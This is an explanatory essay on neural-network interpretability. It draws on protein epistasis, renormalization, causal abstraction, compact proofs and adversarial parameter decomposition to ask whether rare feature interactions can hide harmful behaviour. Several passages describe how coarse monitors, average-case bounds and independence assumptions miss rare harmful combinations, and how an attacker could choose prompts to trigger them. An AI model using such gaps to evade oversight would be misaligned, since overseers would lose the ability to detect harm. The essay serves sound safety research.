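Geneticists can measure a mutation's effect in one reference protein or average it over many genetic backgrounds. The mutation at position 197 has effects of −0.57 in one background and 0.49 in another, which average to only −0.04. The three-way interaction of −1.07 shrinks to −0.29 when averaged over all backgrounds.

*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) gives the example of a protein that works only if it has both of two mutations. The output is 1 with both mutations and 0 otherwise, like the AND neuron.

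| Term | Measured from the unmutated protein | Averaged over all four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 |
| First mutation | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second mutation | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both mutations | 1 | 0.25 |

In the right column, a single mutation's term is added if the mutation is present and subtracted if it is absent. The term for both mutations is added if both are present or both are absent, and subtracted if only one is present. Both columns describe the same protein. When effects are measured from the unmutated protein, the whole effect is an interaction, but in the averaged version, single effects explain two-thirds of the variance.

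With real data, the choice of reference can determine whether a short description exists. When Poelwijk and colleagues measured all effects relative to the blue protein, the significant terms predicted brightness slightly worse than always guessing the average. They needed terms up to the eleventh order for reasonable predictions.

Averages are more useful than a single reference for describing the whole set of variants, but less useful for predicting what a few changes will do to one particular protein. Similarly, in a language model, an interaction averaged over many prompts may be small even if it determines the answer on one of them.

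### Interactions created by a curve

Some interactions arise only because the measured quantity has a minimum and a maximum. Suppose each of three mutations adds 3 to a protein's underlying score, and an S-shaped curve converts the score into a brightness between 0 and 1.

| Mutations present | Score | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.002 |
| Any one | −3 | 0.05 |
| Any two | 0 | 0.50 |
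| All three | 3 | 0.95 |

The mutations' effects simply add on the score scale. On the brightness scale, each mutation alone adds only about 0.04, each pair has an interaction of 0.41, and the three-way interaction is −0.41. Geneticists call this global or nonspecific epistasis because the interactions come from the curve relating score to brightness, not from any special relationship between the mutations. The log-odds example in the first section works the same way.

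Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalyzed 20 datasets with 32 to 160,000 possible variants each, fitting averaged terms together with an S-shaped curve. Single effects explained a median of 91 percent of the variance in variants left out of the fitting. Adding pairwise interactions raised the median to 96 percent, with at least 92 percent explained in every dataset. Without the curve, the corresponding medians were 59 and 87 percent. In one antibody dataset, 99.9 percent of the variants were at the floor of the measurement range, and adding the curve raised the variance explained by single effects from 1 to 97 percent.

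Park and colleagues reanalyzed the fluorescent protein data from Poelwijk's team and found that single and pairwise effects explained about 95 percent of the variance, compared with 87 percent in the earlier analysis. Both teams corrected for a curve, but in different ways, so the choice of correction affects how important higher-order effects appear.

### What the dispute is about

Dupic and colleagues, some of whom had produced several of the datasets, criticized an early version of this analysis. They pointed out that ordinary regression makes the same predictions whether its terms are reference-based or averaged, so switching between them can't make a protein simpler. They agreed that high-order terms explain little additional variance, but argued that these terms can still be widespread and important. Some fifth-order terms in their own antibody data reached 0.5, about 100 times their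 estimate of the measurement error.

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reply in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* that regression inflates high-order terms measured from a reference. They simulated slightly noisy measurements of a protein with five sites. The fitted fifth-order terms were larger than all the others, although their true value was zero. This objection seems weaker for the antibody data, which cover variation at 16 sites. A model that stops at the fifth order effectively averages each fifth-order term over about 2,000 backgrounds, so much of the noise should cancel.

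Whether to fit a curve is harder to settle. Dupic and colleagues note that many of the datasets measure binding energy, which they expect to be additive without any correction. They simulated a protein with four real pairwise interactions and no curve, and the errors of an additive model still looked like a curve. When they applied a curve to their own data, the highest order of interaction they needed changed by at most one. Park and colleagues respond that instruments have lower and upper limits even when they measure energy. In their simulations, fitting the curve did not hide real interactions.

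In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) sampled from sets of more than 10 billion possible sequences and found a "remarkably simple" architecture in at least some proteins.

### Rare interactions that decide the outcome

A model limited to single and pairwise effects can, like SPEX, score well overall and still miss a rare interaction. Suppose ten inputs are each on half the time, independently, and each adds 1 to the output when on. When all ten are on, which happens once in 1,024 cases, the output rises by a further 10, to 20. The best model with only single and pairwise effects explains about 97 percent of the variance but predicts 10.5 in that case.

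Park and colleagues looked for proteins like this by counting variants whose measured value differed from the pairwise prediction by more than a fifth of the full range. They found none in six datasets, and in the others these variants made up between 0.02 and 2 percent of the total. Some of the differences may be measurement errors. This low rate is good news for protein engineers, but safety researchers would want to know what the exceptions do.

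Some traits depend entirely on a high-order combination of genetic variants. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, studied an unusual yeast colony shape that appears only when a strain has particular variants at five places in its genome. At each place, they found a gene whose deletion eliminated the trait.

Color vision is a less extreme case. *Epistatic Adaptive Evolution of Human Color Vision* reports the effects of seven mutations in an ancestral eye pigment. Each mutation alone shifted the wavelength the pigment absorbs best by 3 nanometers or less, but 21 of the 120 interactions among the mutations were at least 5 nanometers. However, 60 of the pigments did not work, so the researchers had to infer their peak wavelengths.

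Even a simple system can be hard to learn if most measurements carry little information. In the antibody dataset where almost every variant was at the measurement floor, ten single effects explained 90 percent of the variance, but Park and colleagues needed measurements of about 16,000 of the 65,536 variants to find them. 99 measurements were enough for another antibody with the same number of variants but almost none at the floor. Researchers studying a rare harmful output face a similar problem if they record only whether it occurred. They would learn more from its log-odds, which can vary even when the output almost never appears.

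### How far the comparison carries over

With two options per site, the averaged terms are the same Fourier coefficients that SPEX estimates, apart from a scaling factor. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* (2021) trains neural networks to predict protein properties while favoring solutions with few interactions. On the data from Poelwijk's team, this method needed as few as a third of the training examples to reach the same accuracy. But it treats the network as a function of the protein's sites and does not study interactions between the network's internal features.

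The systems themselves differ in several ways that affect what researchers can conclude.

| Proteins and genes | Neural networks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sites are discrete, and everyone agrees where they are | Features are learned directions that vary in strength | A different dictionary can turn an interaction into a single feature |
| Selection acts on organisms that must survive each mutation | Gradient training adjusts all the weights together | Sign epistasis between features need not block training |
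| Experiments are slow and noisy | Interventions are fast and almost exactly repeatable | Noise is a much smaller problem for high-order terms |
| Combinatorial experiments give each variant equal weight | Only a few hundred of millions of features are active on a token | An average over all combinations would include mostly unnatural states |

The protein results also come from small changes to working proteins. Most experiments varied 16 sites or fewer and held the rest constant, so they probably preserved the protein's overall shape. Park and colleagues suggest that high-order interactions might appear in experiments that change the shape. Similarly, varying a few features on one prompt may miss interactions that appear only when the model is doing something quite different.

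Geneticists' experience with simple baselines applies to neural networks. MULTI-evolve is a method that uses neural networks to predict the combined effects of several mutations. A commentary on preLights criticizes the MULTI-evolve paper for not comparing the method with a simple additive model. If the effects of single mutations usually explain about 90 percent of the variance, a method can predict well without learning any interactions. Interpretability researchers who claim to have captured how features interact should make the same comparison.

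They could also copy the complete experiments. Testing every combination of 13 features on a set of prompts would take 8,192 interventions, or about four hours at the speed the ProxySPEX paper reported for attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the experiment on other kinds of prompts would show whether the same interactions appear in each.

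## Explanation by coarse-grained variables

Geneticists often predict a protein's behavior without high-order terms, but they still describe it mutation by mutation. Physicists who study systems with many parts usually describe them with large-scale variables instead, such as a fluid's pressure. If a network has variables like these, most interactions between its features may not matter for its behavior, and researchers would not have to measure them.

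### Renormalization

Renormalization is a method from physics for finding out which microscopic details still matter at larger scales. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into coarse-graining, which eliminates fine detail, and rescaling, which puts the result into the same form as the original law.

In a long row of tiny magnets, or spins, each spin points up or down. A coupling K makes neighbors tend to point the same way, and a weak field h makes every spin slightly more likely to point up. We group the spins into blocks of two and represent each block by its first spin. Summing over the possible states of the other spins gives a law for the blocks. This law has the same form as the original, but the new coupling K′ satisfies tanh K′ = (tanh K)², and a weak field grows by a factor of 1 + tanh 2K, after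 which we repeat the procedure.

| Original spins per block | Coupling K | Field h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.072 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.074 |

Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows under this procedure, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays about the same. Here K shrinks toward zero, so distant blocks are practically independent and only the field matters at that scale. K still affected the field, which would have stayed at 0.010 without it.

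The hope is that most feature interactions in neural networks behave like K. They might affect the values of a few large-scale variables and could otherwise be left out of any description of the model's behavior.

But coarse-graining can also create interactions. Suppose the spins form a square grid and each pair of neighbors has a coupling of 0.5. Summing over one spin leaves its four neighbors with pairwise couplings of about 0.17 and a four-way coupling of about −0.05, even though the original interactions were all pairwise. Greenspan and colleagues note that removing spins from a grid in this way gives an exact law with long-range interactions, and that dropping these interactions makes the law inexact. Whether the description gets simpler therefore depends on how one groups the parts.

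### Interactions in wide networks

Roberts and Yaida (2021) apply similar methods to neural networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which is based on research with Boris Hanin. They mostly consider fully connected networks with L layers of n neurons, whose weights start at random values. Each neuron sums many signals, and a sum of many independent random signals approximately follows a bell curve. In an infinitely wide network, the sum follows the curve exactly, and the neurons in a layer do not interact. At finite width, interactions of order 1/n appear in the second layer and accumulate in later ones, so their overall strength depends on the ratio L/n.

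If this ratio is close to zero, the theory is simple but describes a network that can't learn new internal representations. If it is small but not negligible, the interactions allow such learning and are still weak enough to calculate as a correction. If it is much larger than one, networks that differ only in their random starting weights behave so differently that no general description works.

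This result gives limited support to the hope that interactions die out. The layers correspond to the blocking steps, and the interactions grow from layer to layer. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes the infinitely wide network as generally an unstable fixed point, so small departures from it tend to grow. But the interactions stay weak because the network is wide compared with its depth.

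GPT-3 has 96 layers and a residual stream of 12,288 numbers, a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.008, which suggests weak interactions. But GPT-3 uses attention, and the main calculations concern networks without it. Roberts and Yaida expect many of their results to apply more broadly, and they show that residual connections raise the ratio at which their description breaks down. They also treat a trained network as a small correction to an infinitely wide one, and we can't tell from the ratio alone whether a language model stays that close during long training on text. They say they checked their formulas experimentally but chose not to print the comparisons.

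A more basic problem with applying the result to features is that the theory defines an interaction between neurons as a statistical dependence across many random choices of starting weights, which is different from the interaction effect between two features in one trained network. The neurons in an infinitely wide network do not interact in the theory's sense, but the network can still learn to compute AND from two inputs by combining the outputs of its random neurons. A network with a small L/n can therefore still have strong interactions between features.

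### Renormalization as a safety proposal

Researchers connected with the organization PIBBSS have proposed using renormalization for AI safety. Their call for projects, *opportunity space renormalization for ai safety*, suggests searching for causally separate features and testing whether coarse variables make fine ones unimportant. At a later stage, researchers would investigate whether a complex property such as deception separates from finer features at any scale.

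Physicists can usually order the parts of a system by distance or energy, but a neural network has no obvious equivalent scale. Greenspan and colleagues discuss several candidates, including the noise level in an image generator, the length of context in a language model and the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which affects how specific its features are. They expect the right scale to be more complicated than any one of these.

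Researchers want the method to guarantee what they call separation of scales. Once the coarse variables are fixed, changes only in the discarded directions should not alter a chosen behavior by more than a stated amount. Researchers could look for violations by disturbing those directions and measuring the behavior.

This is still a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues leave a planned toy model and general-purpose tool for future work. They cite some recent progress, including a less idealized theory of renormalization in deep networks and a candidate scale based on how text divides into tokens. They acknowledge that guarantees proved for idealized cases may weaken in real models.

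### Testing a macroscopic variable

A good macroscopic variable should screen off microscopic detail, meaning that its present value predicts its future as well as the full microscopic state does. The table shows a system that moves at random among four states. We want to know whether we can merge A1 and A2 into A, and B1 and B2 into B.

| Current state | Next A1 | Next A2 | Next B1 | Next B2 | Total for B |
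|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A1 and A2 behave differently in detail, but both lead to B with probability 0.2. B1 and B2 both lead to B with probability 0.7. From any starting state, a two-state description therefore predicts the next letter as well as the four-state one. Mathematicians call such a system strongly lumpable.

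Now suppose we change only the first two rows.

| Current state | Next A1 | Next A2 | Next B1 | Next B2 | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If A1 and A2 are equally likely, the chance of moving from A to B is still 0.2 on average. But it is 0 from A1 and 0.4 from A2, so merging them into A loses information about the chance of moving to B.

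Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, generalize this test. Let X be the full microscopic process and Z the macroscopic variable calculated from it. Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They prove that this is equivalent to causal closure, in which every microscopic difference that affects Z's future also shows up in Z's own past. The review *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of software: changing a program reliably changes what the computer does, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

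They also define computational closure. For each process, they build the simplest machine that predicts it by merging all pasts that give the same forecast. Z is computationally closed if merging states of X's machine produces Z's machine. For variables calculated from the present microscopic state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse is not always true.

One example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule may switch chambers. Forty molecules have about a trillion possible arrangements, but the number in the left chamber has only 41 possible values. That number is enough to predict the probabilities of its own later values. If 30 molecules are on the left, the chosen molecule has a three-quarters chance of being on the left, whichever 30 they are.

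Another example shows that a high-order interaction can follow a very simple law. Each cell in a ring is on or off, and at every step it turns on if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors were on. Each cell affects three updates, its own and its two neighbors', and because three is odd, the parity of the number of cells that are on (whether it is odd or even) never changes. Parity is therefore trivial to predict, but no smaller group of cells reveals it, so the difficulty is knowing to measure it.

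A variable can pass the test without being useful. Pure noise passes, because microscopic detail can't improve predictions of it. Rosas and colleagues therefore also compare the computations at each level, which shows that noise involves no computation. Their case studies are standard models from physics and neuroscience, not trained language models. In one, a random walker moves between the modules of a network, and its current module is an exactly closed variable because all links between modules have the same weight. If the weights were unequal, the walker's exact position could affect where it goes next, and a nearly decomposable network would pass the test only approximately.

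### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction applies a similar idea to interventions inside a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then check whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

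Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it starts by adding the first two. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations that supposedly represent the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now calculate 9 + 3 and answer 12. Geiger and colleagues call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention. The share of such tests that give the predicted answer measures how well the hypothesized algorithm fits the network.

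The method lets researchers check coarse descriptions against a system's microscopic variables, which is rarely possible outside neural networks. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every small variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies.

However, the result depends on how researchers are allowed to match variables to activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching is flexible enough. This can happen because activations often still identify the input, so a complicated translation from activations to variables could calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and a perfect score would then provide no information about the network.

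Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. They may miss real variables as a result, since some small recurrent networks use nonlinear representations. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps therefore seem a sensible default for now, although using them assumes that models store information linearly.

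### The top-down case

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should start from large-scale patterns. Psychologists, for example, rarely explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. Language models are also complex systems, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections. Their weights can take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress what the models do into a paragraph. If that were possible, they suggest, a much smaller model might have been enough.

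They also criticize the record of bottom-up work. For example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later deprioritized sparse autoencoders, partly because they detected harmful intent less well than a simple baseline.

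Their alternative is representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers typically record a model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and find a direction that separates the two groups. They can then monitor activity along that direction, or strengthen or weaken it to change the model's behavior. Hendrycks and Hiscott say this approach has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and has removed dangerous knowledge, but their essay gives no measurements.

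Bottom-up work has a better record than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. The attention heads that check a banana's color and the circuit that tracks nested lists are narrow examples, but researchers have tested both by intervention. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that single components reveal little because models often keep working when whole layers are missing. The ablation evidence suggests, however, that models keep working because other components compensate or do the same job.

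The two approaches also overlap. A direction for honesty is a feature in the sense used here, but researchers chose the concept before looking for it. It still needs the kind of microscopic check that Krakauer and colleagues require for claims of emergence. If the honest examples in a test mostly came from textbooks, the direction might represent textbook style, and it could work well until the model lied in that style. Top-down methods are good for finding candidate variables, and interventions on the network can show whether a candidate represents what its name suggests.

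### Rare combinations

The main objection to coarse variables is that they average over rare combinations of features, which may be the ones that matter for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability on the same grounds, saying that compressed explanations lose the unusual cases where risks often arise. This objection also applies to their own approach, because a single honesty score is a compressed description.

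The objection applies to approximate closure when researchers measure the approximation by its average error. In the first four-state system, closure is exact, so the two-state description is correct from every state, however rarely the system visits it.

Suppose a model's coarse state is "working normally". In one step out of 10,000, a particular combination of features makes the next step certain to be harmful. Otherwise, the next step is always safe. The coarse description gives a 0.01 percent chance of harm at every step, which is right on average but badly wrong when the combination occurs. Knowing whether the combination is present would add only about 0.0015 bits of information per step, so the coarse variable would look almost perfectly closed.

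An attacker could make this error much more common by choosing prompts that produce the combination. Rosas and colleagues describe a related weakness in weakly lumpable systems, where a coarse description works for only some starting conditions.

Physicists call a similar problem dangerous irrelevance. A dangerously irrelevant feature shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behavior. Greenspan and colleagues list this as a way their program could fail. They would like a strict limit on the effect of everything discarded, but consider a probabilistic one more achievable. A probabilistic limit that allowed one exception in 10,000 steps would permit the harmful combination above.

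Researchers can repair a coarse description once they know what it leaves out. In the second four-state system, keeping A1 and A2 separate and merging only B1 and B2 gives three states that pass the test exactly. Researchers could likewise give a dangerous feature combination its own variable, but they would have to find the combination first. A monitor that checks for failed predictions would detect it only after the first harmful step.

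## Proofs and worst-case bounds on what is left unexplained

A coarse description of a network can be right on average and still fail on a rare combination of features. To rule that out, researchers need a bound, a number that the combined effect of everything the description omits cannot exceed. A valid bound is easy to find but hard to make small enough to be useful, because it must allow for the omitted effects all pushing the output in the same direction.

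Suppose an explanation ignores the interactions among 300 active features, which form 44,850 pairs. If each pair changes a logit by at most 0.001, the total change is at most about 45, which happens if all the changes have the same sign. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.2 (0.001 × √44,850). A change of 0.2 would seldom alter the model's answer, but a change of 45 could turn almost any answer into any other. The bound of 45 is therefore vacuous, meaning that researchers learn nothing from it. To prove a tighter bound, they have to show why the changes can't all have the same sign.

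### Turning an explanation into a proof

A program that runs a model on every possible input proves the model's accuracy exactly, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding of the model. A program that always outputs zero is fast and proves that the accuracy is at least zero. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of the model to write programs between these extremes. They judge each program by how much computation it needs and how close its bound is to the true accuracy.

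Each program comes with a proof that its result never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights are. The bound therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be too low to be useful. The program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most damaging values instead of to zero or their average.

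They tested the idea on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

There are 16.8 million possible inputs. Because the head averages the numbers it attends to, a model that is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers must also be right on the inputs that mix them. This reduces the number of cases to check from the fourth power of the vocabulary size to roughly the third. Faster programs also use the head's attention pattern, which depends almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 programs, and the table gives average results for four of them.

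| Program | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95% |
| A faster program | 2 million | 70% |
| The same program without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 35% |

Programs that needed less computation generally relied on more understanding of the model. Among programs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

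### How small errors become large bounds

The last two rows of the table differ because of a problem that arises whenever researchers bound parts separately. Suppose one part of a model adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k depends on the input and ranges from −5 to 5. The two always cancel, but finding the minimum of each part separately, which saves time, gives −5 twice and a lower bound of −10 on the total, although no input produces both minimums. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minimum, which doubled the proven accuracy.

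They found no such remedy for errors without a recognizable structure. The matrix that determines the head's attention scores is a product of four smaller matrices. A very simple approximation of the whole product has a small error. But when they approximated the four matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial.

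Multiplying the four matrices involves three rounds of sums with 32 terms each. Random errors would typically grow by a factor of about √32, or 5.7, in each round, but in the worst case they would grow by a factor of 32. After three rounds, the worst case is roughly 180 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network. If so, understanding the features better would not tighten the bound much.

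### Proofs about groups and modular addition

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) has more success explaining how a network's parts combine. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing both in turn. According to an earlier explanation, each neuron responds in the same way to all the rearrangements in certain sets, called cosets. Wu and colleagues agree that neurons do this, but it doesn't determine how the neurons work together. When they turned the explanation into a program that allowed for every possibility it left open, the accuracy they could prove was vacuous for all the networks.

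Their own explanation specifies how the neurons fit together. The program uses it to build an idealized network, whose symmetry allows a single forward pass to check every input. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points in the ideal network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

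This program proved that 45 percent of the networks were at least 95 percent accurate, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. It proved nothing for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation, for instance because some of the required neurons were missing.

The proofs revealed a gap in the coset explanation that interventions had not. Earlier researchers had tested the explanation by intervening on a network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network where the explanation could not hold, the results were qualitatively similar. But they don't treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever wrote the program may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

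In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 ReLU neurons turn one into the other. They found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral with a simple formula, which can replace the hundreds of nonlinear neurons much as a macroscopic variable replaces microscopic ones.

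Yip and colleagues tested every input and found that the rectangles missed the integral by 3 to 5 percent on average. Without testing every input, they could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70 percent. A bound under 100 percent counts as non-vacuous here, but theirs is still more than ten times the actual error. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. The bound doesn't account for this because Yip and colleagues couldn't find an efficient way to calculate the cancellation.

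*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any other method. For now, this seems a better use for them than certifying that a model is safe, because the models are so small that researchers can test every input, and because the guarantees concern average accuracy. A proof of 95 percent accuracy on the task with four numbers would still be correct if the model failed on almost 800,000 inputs, even if one of them triggered a harmful response.

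### Isolating the error from feature interactions

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a method for deriving a proof from a crosscoder, which would work for any model that has one. The proof tracks errors from layer to layer with the same kind of recursion used earlier for replaced layers, and splits the new error at each layer into two parts.

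Let u be the list of feature strengths, Du the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer's activations, and D′u its reconstruction of the next layer's. The original layer computes f. For each feature v, let gᵥ(uᵥ) be an estimate of what that feature contributes to the next layer, based only on its own strength. Then

‖f(Du) − D′u‖ ≤ ‖f(Du) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − D′u‖,

where the double bars mean the size of a vector. The first term on the right is the interaction error. It would be zero if the features' effects simply added up and each gᵥ described its feature's effect correctly. The second term compares the sum of the separate estimates with the crosscoder's reconstruction, and researchers can bound it one feature at a time.

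For an MLP layer, the paper's estimate keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, and the proof's error bound is the sum of the sizes of all the other contributions. Suppose a ReLU neuron with no bias receives 3 from its dominant feature and 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 from four others. The other contributions cancel, so the neuron outputs 3 with or without them. The error bound is still 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, as large as the output.

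Even with this crude treatment, the bound was not vacuous for a single MLP layer. For the whole model, the error terms are too large to give a useful bound, and they compound from layer to layer. The proof is also incomplete because the researchers have not yet derived bounds for attention layers or layer normalization. They expanded one attention head's scores into pairs of features, and in an example text one pair was much stronger than the rest, so a short description of attention may be possible.

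The researchers did not expect a useful bound for the whole model, because a crosscoder lists features without the circuits that connect them. They use the size of the interaction error to measure how much is left to explain through those circuits. A tighter proof could keep several features at each neuron and calculate their interactions exactly, but this would take more computation.

### Assuming independence

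Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could deal with compounding errors by replacing worst-case proofs with "heuristic guarantees" about the typical case. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. In a heuristic argument, researchers treat quantities as independent unless they know of a connection between them, and revise the estimate as they find more connections. For the 44,850 pairs, they would start from a typical total of about 0.2 instead of a maximum of 45.

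A proven bound remains true whatever anyone discovers later, but new facts can move a heuristic estimate in either direction. Suppose a harmful output requires two features to be active together, and each is active on one token in 1,000. If they are assumed to be independent, the estimate is that both are active on one token in a million. If researchers then notice that both respond to chemistry, and that the second is active on a tenth of the tokens that activate the first, the estimate rises to one in 10,000. If they also find that a later attention head blocks the output nine times out of ten, the estimated rate of the harmful output falls to one in 100,000.

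The main weakness is that an unnoticed interaction makes the estimate wrong. Suppose five features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, mostly independently, but a rare phrase activates all five together on one token in a million. Assuming independence gives a probability of one in 10 billion, which is too low by a factor of about 10,000. Checking pairs would hardly help, because each pair would occur together only about 1 percent more often than expected, and in a sample of 100 million tokens that excess would be no larger than the typical sampling error. Each triple would occur about twice as often as expected, so testing triples could reveal the problem, but a large dictionary has too many triples to test.

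An attacker makes this weakness worse by searching for the inputs on which the usual independence fails. Heuristic estimates therefore seem better suited to predicting accidental failures than to ruling out deliberate ones.

### Searching for the worst combination

Researchers can also search directly for damaging combinations, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in adversarial parameter decomposition, their method for splitting a network's weights into simple pieces. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. A separate network rates each piece's importance on each token, and on average only 205 pieces are important on a given token.

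A test that allows any combination of the unimportant pieces to be weakened or removed is stricter than one that only removes them all at once. Two pieces that add 5 and −5 to a score would pass the easier test because they cancel out. Removing only one would change the score by 5, so the stricter test counts both as important.

Training combines random removals with damaging ones found by an optimizer. Training with random removals alone produced decompositions in which an optimizer could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

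Random removals raise the finished decomposition's prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84 nats. The table shows the results when the optimizer chooses the removals. Divergence here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the reduced model makes the same predictions as the original and grows as their predictions differ more.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original |
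|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Under the usual definition, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 11. After 160 steps, the optimizer had therefore made the predictions far worse than if the model had ignored the prompt, by removing only pieces, or fractions of pieces, that the method had rated unimportant.

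### Merging explanations

Bushnaq and colleagues want this robustness mainly because it would let them combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the model. Suppose one set of pieces explains the output on one prompt and another set explains the output on a second prompt. A model that contains both sets should work on both prompts, because on the first prompt the pieces added from the second set are unimportant pieces left in place, which should make no difference. Researchers could then keep adding prompts until they had described the behavior of the whole network.

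A simple example shows why the weaker requirement would not allow this. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, and someone splits this weight into three pieces of 2, 2 and −2. They call the first piece important for one prompt, the second important for another and the third never important. Each prompt's explanation works when all the other pieces are removed. But keeping the pieces for both prompts multiplies the input by 4, which is wrong for both. With a separate piece for every example, this trick could reproduce a whole dataset without revealing anything about the network.

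Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little interference. Suppose 1,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a score at random. Their total is typically about ±0.3, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5. A test that required complete robustness would therefore count many of these circuits as important, although the network isn't using them.

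Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimizer choose one set of removals for a whole batch of text, 128 passages of 512 tokens in this test, to stop it from exploiting noise on single tokens. The divergence of 40.2 came from such a shared set, so noise on single tokens probably doesn't account for all of it. They think much greater robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much they need for merging explanations, or whether their current decomposition has enough.

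They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make when studying or editing a model. This is reasonable for those purposes but less reassuring about attacks, because an unusual prompt might make interference line up without anyone removing a piece. The search doesn't test this directly, since it varies the removals and not the prompt.

### Comparing the guarantees

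The 44,850 pairs show how differently these methods treat the same uncertainty.

| | Proof | Heuristic estimate | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the pairs | The total is never more than 45 | The total is typically about 0.2 | The total can be at least as large as the biggest one found |
| Effect of overlooking a strong interaction | The bound remains true | The estimate may be far too low or too high | The worst case may remain undiscovered |
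| Effect of more work | The bound may get tighter | The estimate may move either way | The biggest total found may increase |

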